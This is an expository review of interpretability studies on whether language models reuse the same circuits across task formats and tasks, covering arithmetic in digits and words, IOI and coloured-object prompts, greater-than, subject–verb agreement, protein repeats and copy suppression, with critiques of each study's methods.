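| Circuit found on | Qwen3-8B, digits | Qwen3-8B, words | Llama-3.1-8B, digits | Llama-3.1-8B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
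| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The calculation circuits for number words and digits are nearly interchangeable. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit found on number words works as well on digits as the circuit found on digits. This is stronger evidence of sharing than overlap between the circuits alone.

The separation between calculating and spelling out is less clear. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use different circuits even when the expression is the same, but in Qwen3-8B the spelling circuit recovers 0.48 of the performance on arithmetic in digits, 80% of what the digit circuit recovers. The digit circuit transfers much less well to spelling, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit.

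Circuit size probably explains part of this asymmetry. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so a model could succeed at spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" by naming the first number. That task needs few edges, so a circuit with 2.5% of the model's edges has room for others that happen to help with arithmetic. The calculation circuit reaches only about 0.6 at that size, so calculation needs more edges.

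Kisako and colleagues then used the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuit chosen this way transferred less well to arithmetic, so the two tasks looked more distinct than they had when circuits were matched by size instead of performance.

### Why the arithmetic results differ

De Varda and colleagues found limited overlap between the circuits for digits and words, while the other two studies found extensive sharing. Differences between the studies could explain much of this disagreement.

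| | de Varda and colleagues | Naganna and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts compared | MLP neurons | MLP neurons in later layers | Edges between heads and MLP blocks |
| Circuit size | Top 1% | Best overlap at 50–100 per layer | Top 2.5%, 5%, or enough for 0.85 faithfulness |
| Other formats | English, Spanish and Italian words | Code and word problems | English words |
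| Accuracy in other formats | Median 6.8–36.4% | 100%, by selection | 41–85% |
| Main test of sharing | Overlap and its link to accuracy | Ablation and patching | Running each circuit on the other task |

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether they excluded problems the model got wrong. Naganna and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved, so they found what successful runs have in common. De Varda and colleagues included the failures, which were the majority in every verbal format. If models fail on verbal formats because they don't engage their arithmetic neurons, the same model could show a shared circuit when only solved problems are counted and low overlap when failures are included.

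The problems also differ in difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 38% of de Varda and colleagues' problems written in words, but 85% of those from Kisako and colleagues, who used smaller numbers and scored only the first token of each answer. "Twenty" would therefore count as correct when the answer was "twenty-seven".

The answer format could also affect the overlap. In Naganna and colleagues' experiments, the model always answered with a single number token, even in word problems, so neurons that raise the score of "66" would be useful in all three formats. De Varda and colleagues gave an example in the target format, which probably led the models to answer in words. Neurons that directly promote number tokens would then matter less, even if the model calculated the sum in the same way. Kisako and colleagues' verbal problems also had answers in words, yet their circuits transferred well,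 so answer vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

Edges between whole components are also a coarser unit than neurons. Two formats can rely on the same MLP block while using different neurons inside it. The connections to that block would count as shared at the edge level, even though there might be little overlap at the neuron level. The same caution applies to Franco and colleagues' comparison of IOI circuits in four languages.

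The size of the neuron sets alone can't explain the gap between the two studies. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, so the overlap in Naganna and colleagues' study peaked at about 0.3–0.7% of a layer, close to de Varda and colleagues' 1%. But Naganna and colleagues excluded the first half of the model and took the same number of neurons from each remaining layer, whereas de Varda and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole model. The most direct comparison would use the same problems and neurons, with separate circuits for right and wrong answers in each format.

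### Circuit stability and generalization

If a model uses the same circuit for every version of a task, we might expect it to handle new versions better. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, developed this idea into a measure. It gives every edge a score, equal to the average change in a performance metric when that edge is ablated:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

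Here L is the metric and e is the edge. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit, because it doesn't require a cutoff to decide which edges belong. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks the edges by score for each version and calculates the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. A model's circuit stability is the average of this correlation over pairs of versions.

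Sun applied the measure to addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 versions of the task, one for each pairing of first and second numbers from one to eight digits long. Linking versions with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five groups, including one for numbers of equal length and separate ones for problems with a longer first or second number. Sun argues that a model that understood addition should treat these last two kinds of problem alike, because swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum.

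Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy. It was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% in the reverse order. But versions with different circuits didn't always differ in accuracy. The model was right 34% of the time when an eight-digit number came before a three-digit one and 33% in the reverse order, even though these two versions belong to different circuit groups.

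As with the subject–verb agreement templates, the circuits might differ only because the relevant tokens have moved. When the longer number comes second, the digits to be added appear at different places in the prompt. Sun acknowledges that the measure doesn't detect when two circuits implement the same algorithm, and defends this by arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalize better.

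A second experiment shows that more circuit stability isn't always desirable. Sun tested phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses don't affect the answer in expressions containing only "not", but adding them led the model to use significantly different circuits and reduced its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contained "and" or "or", where parentheses can change the answer, the circuits also differed, but performance changed much less.

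Sun thinks circuits should differ when the logic of the problem differs. That is reasonable, but it means the measure alone can't predict success. The circuits differed significantly in every comparison, and Sun needed the rules of logic to tell which differences were a bad sign. For a less formal task, such as grading an essay, it may be hard to say in advance which prompts should use the same circuit.

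Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, raised accuracy and stability on sports questions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But the "versions" in this test were five random parts of one dataset, so, as Sun notes, comparing them in effect measures how much the edge scores vary between samples. A clearer signal on prompts the model handles well could raise stability without any change in how the model generalizes.

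### Does sharing a circuit cause success?

The correlations don't establish that a more widely shared circuit makes a model more accurate. More training on arithmetic might produce both a more widely shared circuit and better accuracy on problems written in words. De Varda and colleagues compared only 13 models of very different sizes, so they can't rule this out. Sun's addition results come from a single model, and Sun describes the causal link between circuit instability and failure only as "potential".

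The relationship within each model is harder to explain by training or size, since the same model gave both the correct and the incorrect answers. De Varda and colleagues also tested the relationship by intervention. They ran a model on the problem with its signs reversed and replaced the digit circuit's activations with those from the original problem. The more this restored the model's original answer, the more often that answer was correct. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and stronger than for random neurons.

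This confirms that the neurons have more influence on the answer when the model is right. It doesn't show that increasing their influence would let the model solve the problems it gets wrong. An early error, such as misreading "forty-four", could leave the digit circuit without usable input, in which case low loading would be a symptom of the failure.

The experiment on lexical task heads comes closer to testing whether using a shared mechanism causes the model to succeed. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts, which preserved information about the task and removed most of what was specific to any one answer. When patching in these averages made the model name the right capital, the model couldn't simply have copied "Tokyo" from a single successful run. This supports the idea that some prompts fail because they don't activate a shared mechanism strongly enough. But the patch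 repaired only some of the failures, and the tasks all have simple names, so we can't conclude whether the same is true of arithmetic.

A comparable experiment in arithmetic would have to strengthen the digit circuit without supplying the result. Researchers could, for instance, average the activations from many correctly solved additions with different sums. They could then rerun problems in words that the model had failed, insert these averages before the answer becomes readable in the activations, and check whether accuracy rises. Averages from subtraction problems would be a good control because they should not help the model add.

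## Are parts shared because tasks are related, or because they are general?

It isn't surprising when the circuits for two wordings of the same task overlap, but overlap between different tasks is harder to interpret. The tasks might require a similar computation, such as choosing one of several items in the prompt. Or the shared parts might be ones the model needs for almost everything, in which case overlap between two wordings of a single task would also be weak evidence that the model processes them the same way.

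### Names and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They found every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but the negative mover head, 19.1, behaved differently. It attends to the second "John" and lowers John's score, which helps the model, instead of lowering the right name's score.

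The second task, Colored Objects, has no names or givers. The prompt starts with a solved example, which shows that the answer should be a colour. It then lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", followed by a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one on only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts. Guessing among the three would give 33%.

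The model handles this task much as it handles IOI. Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question repeats an earlier word. Three "content gatherer" heads carry information about the question to the last token, where mover heads attend to the colours and copy one. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, but doing the same to random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

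The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total and share 25 of them, an overlap of 78%. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 4%. Only the IOI circuit includes the three S-Inhibition heads and head 19.1, and only the Colored Objects circuit includes the content gatherers.

This figure probably isn't typical of pairs of tasks, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects for a strategy that already looked similar to the one for IOI. The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects were the same for both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, none were, but five of the top ten IOI heads still acted as movers or negative movers on Colored Objects, so heads were more likely to keep their function across the two tasks than to stay in the top ten.

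### Making one circuit behave like the other

The S-Inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. To test what would happen if these heads marked the wrong candidates, as they do in IOI, Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-Inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention from the last token equally between the two wrong colours.

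| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three S-Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The intervention is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap because it tests what the shared heads do and how they interact, which a count of shared heads can't show. The IOI account predicts that the mover heads will attend less to whatever the S-Inhibition heads mark. This held for colours as well as names, and in prompts where no wrong colour had to appear twice.

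However, the researchers had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong, and with three options this reveals the answer. The rise to 93.7% therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could have solved these prompts by itself. The result for head 19.1 alone is particularly weak evidence, because that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The shift in the mover heads' attention is more informative, because it requires the signal to pass from one group of heads to another.

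The experiment shows only that the connection works on the new task when researchers activate it. Without this intervention, the S-Inhibition heads slightly hurt performance on Colored Objects. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would test how much the effect depends on these three heads.

### Where the greater-than circuit gives wrong answers

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced the circuit for this task. Attention heads bring the last two digits of the starting year to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 use those digits to raise the scores of later years. On the original template, the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance, measured as the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

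They then ran the same circuit on three related kinds of prompt, in which YY stands for any two digits. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on prompts where an event "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges for luxury goods. It recovered only 67.8% on rising sequences such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", but adding one MLP block and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

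The circuit also runs on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. If an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the missing year should be earlier than 17YY, but GPT-2 small predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with dates BC, where the years should count down. Hanna and colleagues found that the model uses the same circuit in both cases.

The opposite failure occurs with "17YY is smaller than 17". The greater-than circuit could complete this prompt correctly, but the model instead repeats YY, using an entirely different set of heads and MLP blocks.

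These errors help explain what triggers the circuit. If it responded to the need for a larger number, it should operate on "is smaller than" prompts and not on reversed date ranges. GPT-2 small seems to respond more to the look of a range or sequence than to the comparison the prompt requires. Two prompts can therefore share a circuit even when its method is wrong for one of them, and prompts that need the same comparison can use different circuits. The researchers describe this part of their study as mainly qualitative, so exactly which prompts trigger the circuit remains uncertain.

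### Overlap and performance across tasks

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) later studied transfer between tasks more systematically in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They compared nine tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, three versions of greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and matching capitals to countries in both directions. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They ran every circuit on every other task and divided its score by the score of the task's own circuit.

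Circuits that overlapped more also transferred better. Faithfulness across tasks correlated with both node overlap (heads and MLP blocks), at 0.86, and edge overlap, at 0.83.

Much of this correlation probably comes from task pairs with either low or high overlap. Most pairs had low edge overlap, often between 0.05 and 0.15, and almost no transfer, while the greater-than variants overlapped heavily and transferred well. A few pairs like the greater-than variants can produce a high correlation even if overlap predicts transfer poorly for the pairs in between.

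Transfer is less predictable when circuits overlap moderately. The circuit for naming a category, as in completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The greater-than circuits for prices and for sequences had a similar overlap, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

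The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably explains why it worked on more tasks. Hanna and colleagues tried to account for size by measuring how much of one circuit the other contained. This measure captured some of the asymmetry but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as greater-than and category naming.

A count of shared parts also weights them all equally, although one missing edge can disable a circuit. In one automated search, the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the known IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0. For subject–verb agreement, one search method's circuits failed until they were very large, probably because the smaller ones lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

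Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found a similar mismatch between overlap and performance. They trained a small model with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing a string, and found a circuit of individual neurons for each operation. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20–0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 0.36–0.42. Yet these three performed worse on other tasks than most of the circuits did. The swap circuit, for example, correctly reversed 27% of strings, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit. Some of that 27% may not reflect an ability to reverse, since swapping the ends of a two- or three-symbol string also reverses it.

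Average scores can hide this kind of failure. When the researchers ran the copy circuit on the swap task, its similarity to the full model's predictions was 0.64 over all output symbols. But most symbols stay in place in a swap, so copying gets them right. At the positions where the two operations give different answers, the similarity was 0.01.

The ablation method may have exaggerated the separation between tasks. The researchers fixed the neurons outside each circuit at their averages over that circuit's own task, where every prompt contains the same instruction. When the copy circuit is run on a swap prompt, the neurons outside it could therefore still carry some of the instruction to copy, although they are supposed to carry no information.

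Mondorf and colleagues found that neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but a circuit with the neurons of both did so with 78% accuracy. They interpret this as a sign of modularity, but larger circuits also tended to work on more tasks in their experiments. Adding random neurons to one circuit, in the same number as the other circuit contributes, would help show whether the gain depends on which circuits are combined.

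### The specificity objection

Li and Subramani argue that studies like Merullo and colleagues' don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. They tested whether circuits are task-specific in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used 1,000 prompts per task and selected the highest-scoring 10% of components for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

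In the two Gemma-2 models, the circuits EAP-IG found for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62–1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. By the usual reasoning, this would suggest that the models evaluate "true and false" with the same mechanism they use to work out who received a drink.

The circuits overlap because they consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the model has few of these. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of the circuits in one Gemma-2 model and 98.5% in the other. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has about 24 components. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 22, which gives a minimum overlap of about 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

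Individual MLP neurons overlapped far less. Their overlap, averaged over all pairs of tasks, was at most 0.12 in every model and at every circuit size tested. In the main setting, the two sets of science questions overlapped by 0.35–0.56, and no other pair exceeded 0.19. We would most expect those two sets to share a mechanism, because they come from the same benchmark.

The search method also had a large effect on overlap. Across the five models, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, which uses different rules to trace each component's contribution to the answer.

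To see whether the overlap mattered for performance, Li and Subramani ablated each circuit and measured the damage to every task. For task A, they calculated

specificity gap = (drop on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A after ablating each other task's circuit)

A large gap means that a circuit matters especially for its own task. A gap near 0 means that removing another task's circuit does just as much harm. These are the average gaps in percentage points of accuracy, with ablated activations set either to zero or to their average:

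| Unit and search method | Gap, set to zero | Gap, set to average |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating the component circuits tended to do more damage than ablating random components, but it hurt other tasks about as much as the tasks the circuits were found for. So even if two tasks share components and both need them, this doesn't show that the tasks share an algorithm.

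The parts that differed between circuits generally weren't task-specific either. Ablating the components that two circuits shared usually did more damage than ablating the unshared ones. Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating those components removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

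The near-zero gap for components needs careful interpretation. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, so in the Gemma-2 models, removing one circuit can't do much more damage than removing another. The tasks could still use different neurons inside those blocks.

The neurons that recur across a task's prompts are fairly specific to that task, but they leave out most of the neurons identified as important for any one prompt. A median of only about 4% of the neurons in an individual prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% for components under EAP-IG.

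For IOI, the recurring parts may not help choose the name. Ablating the IOI neuron circuits left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani likewise found that removing the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma-2-2B left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features, however, sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, searching for parts shared across template prompts can find those that encode the template instead of those that perform the task.

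### General parts as a form of reuse

A defender of reuse can reply that general-purpose parts are what we should expect if models reuse parts across tasks. Li and Subramani themselves raise the possibility that training favours operations a model can apply in many situations, such as retrieving an earlier word, and that this could help it generalize. On this view, the shared parts deserve study in their own right. Merullo and colleagues likewise hope to explain models using a fairly small number of general building blocks.

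Some shared heads look like general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and three of them were attention heads. Head 15.18 gave 47% of its attention to the names in IOI and 34% to the digits in addition, so it may pick out important words in many kinds of prompt. Head 4.10 mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is common among heads that are largely inactive. The other 14 were MLP blocks, whose functions were not examined.

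The reply is reasonable, but it implies that overlap is weak evidence that two particular tasks are connected. Almost any amount of overlap would also be compatible with the reuse of general parts, so that explanation needs a more specific prediction before an experiment can test it.

A third task can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose tasks A and B seem to need the same computation, while C seems not to need it but has a similar format and difficulty. Researchers would find all three circuits with the same method and unit of analysis, then ablate the parts that A and B share but that are missing from C's circuit. Performance should fall on A and B. It should stay nearly the same on C if those parts carry out a computation specific to A and B, but fall about as much if they are general.

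Merullo and colleagues provide part of this comparison by also tracing circuits in GPT-2 Medium for the greater-than task and for naming a country's capital. Only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit appeared in the IOI circuit, and 4 appeared in the Colored Objects circuit. The capitals circuit shared 4 of its 16 components with both.

Of the 25 heads common to IOI and Colored Objects, three induction heads and four mover heads also appear in the greater-than or capitals circuit. The other 18 appear in neither, so most of the overlap is hard to explain by heads that every task needs. But greater-than and capitals are fairly weak controls, because neither requires the model to choose among several items in the prompt. The 18 heads might serve any task that involves such a choice, which would make them more general than the IOI account implies but less general than the MLP blocks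 in Gemma-2.

The transfer results of Hanna and colleagues in 2024 support the same conclusion. The circuits for every pair of their nine tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, yet most circuits scored near zero on prompts from unrelated tasks. This is consistent with the ablation results, because removing a general part can harm many tasks, but keeping only general parts usually isn't enough to perform any of them. Successful transfer between circuits of similar size is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than equal damage from ablation.

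Whether tasks count as related may depend on their format as much as their content. Under RelP, the multiple-choice questions about colours had a component overlap of 0.46–0.86 with the science questions. The colour questions require reading a short passage and the science questions require scientific knowledge, but both are answered by choosing a letter. If a control task used a different answer format, the science questions could appear to share a mechanism for reasoning when they mainly share one for selecting letters.

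The same comparison would help with reworded prompts. For instance, to test whether active and passive IOI sentences share a mechanism for finding the recipient, researchers could use repeating the first name in a sentence of the same length as the third task. Parts that mattered for both IOI versions but not for this control would more likely help identify the recipient than copy names in general.

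## Do circuits from templates operate in natural text?

Even when researchers reword a prompt, they usually write the new version themselves. Some also test a circuit on "natural" language, but they use that phrase for three different kinds of test.

Some researchers write a sentence that looks natural. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that induction heads drive a model's predictions on artificial token sequences. Its "natural language example" is a sentence the researchers built around words such as "the" and "New", which many different words can follow. Others take sentences from a corpus, such as Wikipedia, and keep those that fit the task. Researchers can also record what one component does across a large sample of text, wherever it affects the model's prediction of the next word.

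What a successful test shows depends on the text used. Researchers control the content of sentences they invent, so surprises are unlikely. Corpus sentences contain wording that nobody chose for the experiment, but selecting them by task may leave only those that resemble the template. Studying a component in unselected text can reveal unexpected functions, but researchers have mostly done this for single attention heads, not whole circuits.

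### Patching sentences of different lengths

Activation patching is hard to use on ordinary sentences because they do not line up token by token or come with matched counterfactuals. Replacing an activation with an average removes the need for a counterfactual, but researchers still have to decide which tokens to average over.

Haklay and colleagues relax the need for alignment with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same series of labelled spans. In a prompt about a war that lasted from 1453, "war" fills the subject span. In another prompt, "Black Plague" fills it, although it is longer. The search then works as follows:

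1. Score every edge in each prompt, treating the same edge at different tokens separately.
2. Add up the scores of all edges that link the same two components and run between the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over all prompts, and build a circuit from the most important edges.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate its edges back into edges between that prompt's own tokens, and ablate the rest.

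Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas and apply them. The schemas worked better when the language model also received information about which tokens most affected the output of the model under study. For the greater-than task, the language model at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span. With the extra information, it separated the last two digits from the first two, as the human-designed schema did. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas and needed far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position.

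Schemas solve only part of the problem. Haklay and colleagues tested them on IOI, greater-than and 33 sentence templates from WinoBias, a benchmark for gender bias in interpreting pronouns. The prompts vary in length but still come from templates. A schema also requires every prompt to contain the same spans in the same order. An active sentence and its passive version often mention the giver and the recipient in opposite orders, so they couldn't share a schema that labels those roles. Adding up scores within a span can also bring back some of the cancellation the method is meant to avoid.

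### An agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences

The most detailed test on corpus sentences concerns subject–verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit in Pythia-1b using 400 pairs of prompts such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The model should continue the first with a singular verb and the second with a plural verb. The subjects were sixteen nouns for people, such as "guard" and "pilot".

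They ranked neurons with RelP, added a few that another method had identified, and removed those that made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. Head 13.7 carries the subject's number to the last token, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of verb forms. Five of those eight work against the correct verb form.

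The researchers measured the agreement gap G, the average log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. They then replaced the circuit's activations with those from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number:

sufficiency = (G before the swap − G after the swap) / (G before the swap − G on the opposite sentence)

On the original template, the swap changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.30. The gap on the opposite sentence was −3.48, so the swap covered 5.78 of the 6.96 difference between the two sentences, a sufficiency of 83%. The study also measured necessity, the share of the gap that disappears when averages replace the circuit's activations.

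The swap leaves the rest of the model running normally, whereas a faithfulness test ablates it. A high score therefore shows that the circuit can control the choice of verb, but not that it is sufficient for that choice when the rest of the model is ablated.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
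| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing after the subject | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues selected 80 naturalistic sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the text up to the verb, changed past-tense verbs to the present, and wrote the counterfactuals by hand. For example, the counterfactual for "The origins of Imagism are" was "The origin of Imagism is".

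The circuit controls agreement almost as well on these sentences as on the original template, but the sentences closely resemble that template. All 80 begin with "The" followed immediately by the subject, and nearly all continue with a prepositional phrase. The model's input also includes none of the preceding article. The sentences do have a much wider vocabulary and longer phrases, such as "The levels of ionizing radiation on Io, Europa, and Ganymede". The result is good evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the 16 nouns for people, but little evidence about how well it works on questions, pronoun subjects or sentences that open with a long clause.

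### The adverb that breaks the circuit

Yao and colleagues also made small changes to the original template:

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective in the phrase | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives in the phrase | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
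| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Sufficiency stays between 81% and 88% for every change except the adverb. With "often" at the end, the swap lowers the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still scores the verb form that fits the original subject slightly higher. The model's own gap on the opposite sentence is −3.87, so it handles these sentences well and must use something outside the circuit to do so.

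Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last token work only directly after a noun phrase. They suggest keeping the earlier parts of the circuit fixed and searching for other neurons that take over after an adverb. Head 13.7 could also be responsible, because it too acts at the last token and might attend less to the subject when that token is an adverb.

None of the 80 Wikipedia sentences has an adverb just before the verb, although adverbs are common there in English. The 82% average on these sentences therefore couldn't have revealed this failure. Testing on so few corpus sentences doesn't replace testing deliberate changes to a template.

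The circuit's activations also transfer unevenly between templates. When the researchers inserted activations from the longer templates into "The guard", sufficiency was 85–93%, compared with 78% for activations from other prompts of the same short form. Inserting activations from the short prompts into the longer templates gave only 53–59%.

The subject's position might be responsible, and it might also explain the template clusters among Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits. In the short prompt, the subject is the last word, so the activations might carry too weak a signal for the longer sentences.

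All of these results concern one trained network. In ten training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, the leading agreement head's location ranged from layer 16 to layer 23. Even within Pythia-1b, a different head was the leading one early in training, and head 13.7 replaced it while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Artificial and natural repeats in proteins

It's hard to find the same task in both artificial and natural English without changing much else. Proteins make this easier. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied two models that read a protein as a string of amino acids. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to fill it in using the rest of the sequence. They used three kinds of repeat:

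- Artificial repeats: strings of 200 random amino acids that contain two identical copies of a segment.
- Natural exact repeats: real proteins in which the two copies are identical.
- Natural approximate repeats: real proteins in which up to half of the amino acids differ between the copies. The hidden one matches its counterpart but is next to a mutation.

The larger model, ESM-3, was right on 99.8% of artificial repeats, 99.0% of natural exact repeats and 79.0% of approximate ones. Pomerants and colleagues kept only the sequences that the model had completed correctly. For the counterfactual, they replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. These substitutes come from a standard table, so even natural sequences have a matched counterfactual, unlike English text.

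They then found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for each kind of repeat. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 required about 14% of the components for artificial and natural exact repeats, and about 17% for approximate repeats. The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components of the other two, and it worked slightly better on each kind of exact repeat than the circuit found on that kind. Neither exact-repeat circuit fully recovered the model's performance on approximate repeats.

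The circuit found on real proteins with exact repeats also fell short on approximate ones, so the important difference was whether the search included imperfect matches, not whether the data was artificial or natural. Some neurons in the approximate-repeat circuit respond to groups of biochemically similar amino acids, which would help the model match a segment with its mutated copy.

Pomerants and colleagues conclude that approximate repeats need additional functions beyond a shared core, but that circuit's larger size may also account for some of its success. Retesting the exact-repeat circuits after enlarging them to 17% of the components would show how much of their shortfall comes from their smaller size.

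Even so, the result suggests looking for a circuit first in the most varied version of a task that the model performs reliably, then testing it on simpler versions. Circuit research usually starts with the cleanest template and moves to harder prompts. Rai and colleagues' results for Llama also support starting with the harder version, since the circuit found on three-person IOI prompts worked on two-person prompts, but the circuit found on two-person prompts did not work on three-person prompts.

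This advice has limits. Making one task harder is different from mixing prompts, which can produce a single circuit that combines separate mechanisms. The model also makes more errors on harder prompts. If researchers discard those errors, as Pomerants and colleagues did with about a fifth of the approximate repeats, the circuit describes only the cases the model answers correctly.

### Copy suppression over web text

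Researchers can avoid selecting sentences by starting from a component instead of a task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the model's training data. In the IOI circuit, this head is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the correct name.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" shows that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small has a more general function than its role on the indirect object identification template. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

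This explains why the head seems to work against the model on IOI prompts. Once the Name Movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier in the prompt, the head suppresses it. This also helps explain why ablating the Name Movers hurts performance so little. Without their prediction, the head has less to suppress and stops lowering the score for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation for the missing Name Movers to the two Negative Name Movers.

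To check the description on web text, they sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most. In 80% of the sample, the same earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

They then tested how much of the head's effect copy suppression could reproduce across all the text. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own scores. An average replaced the rest. They measured how far the predictions diverged from the intact model's, using KL divergence, and calculated

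share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%. This is unusually strong evidence for a description of a head's main function, because nobody chose the text to fit the description.

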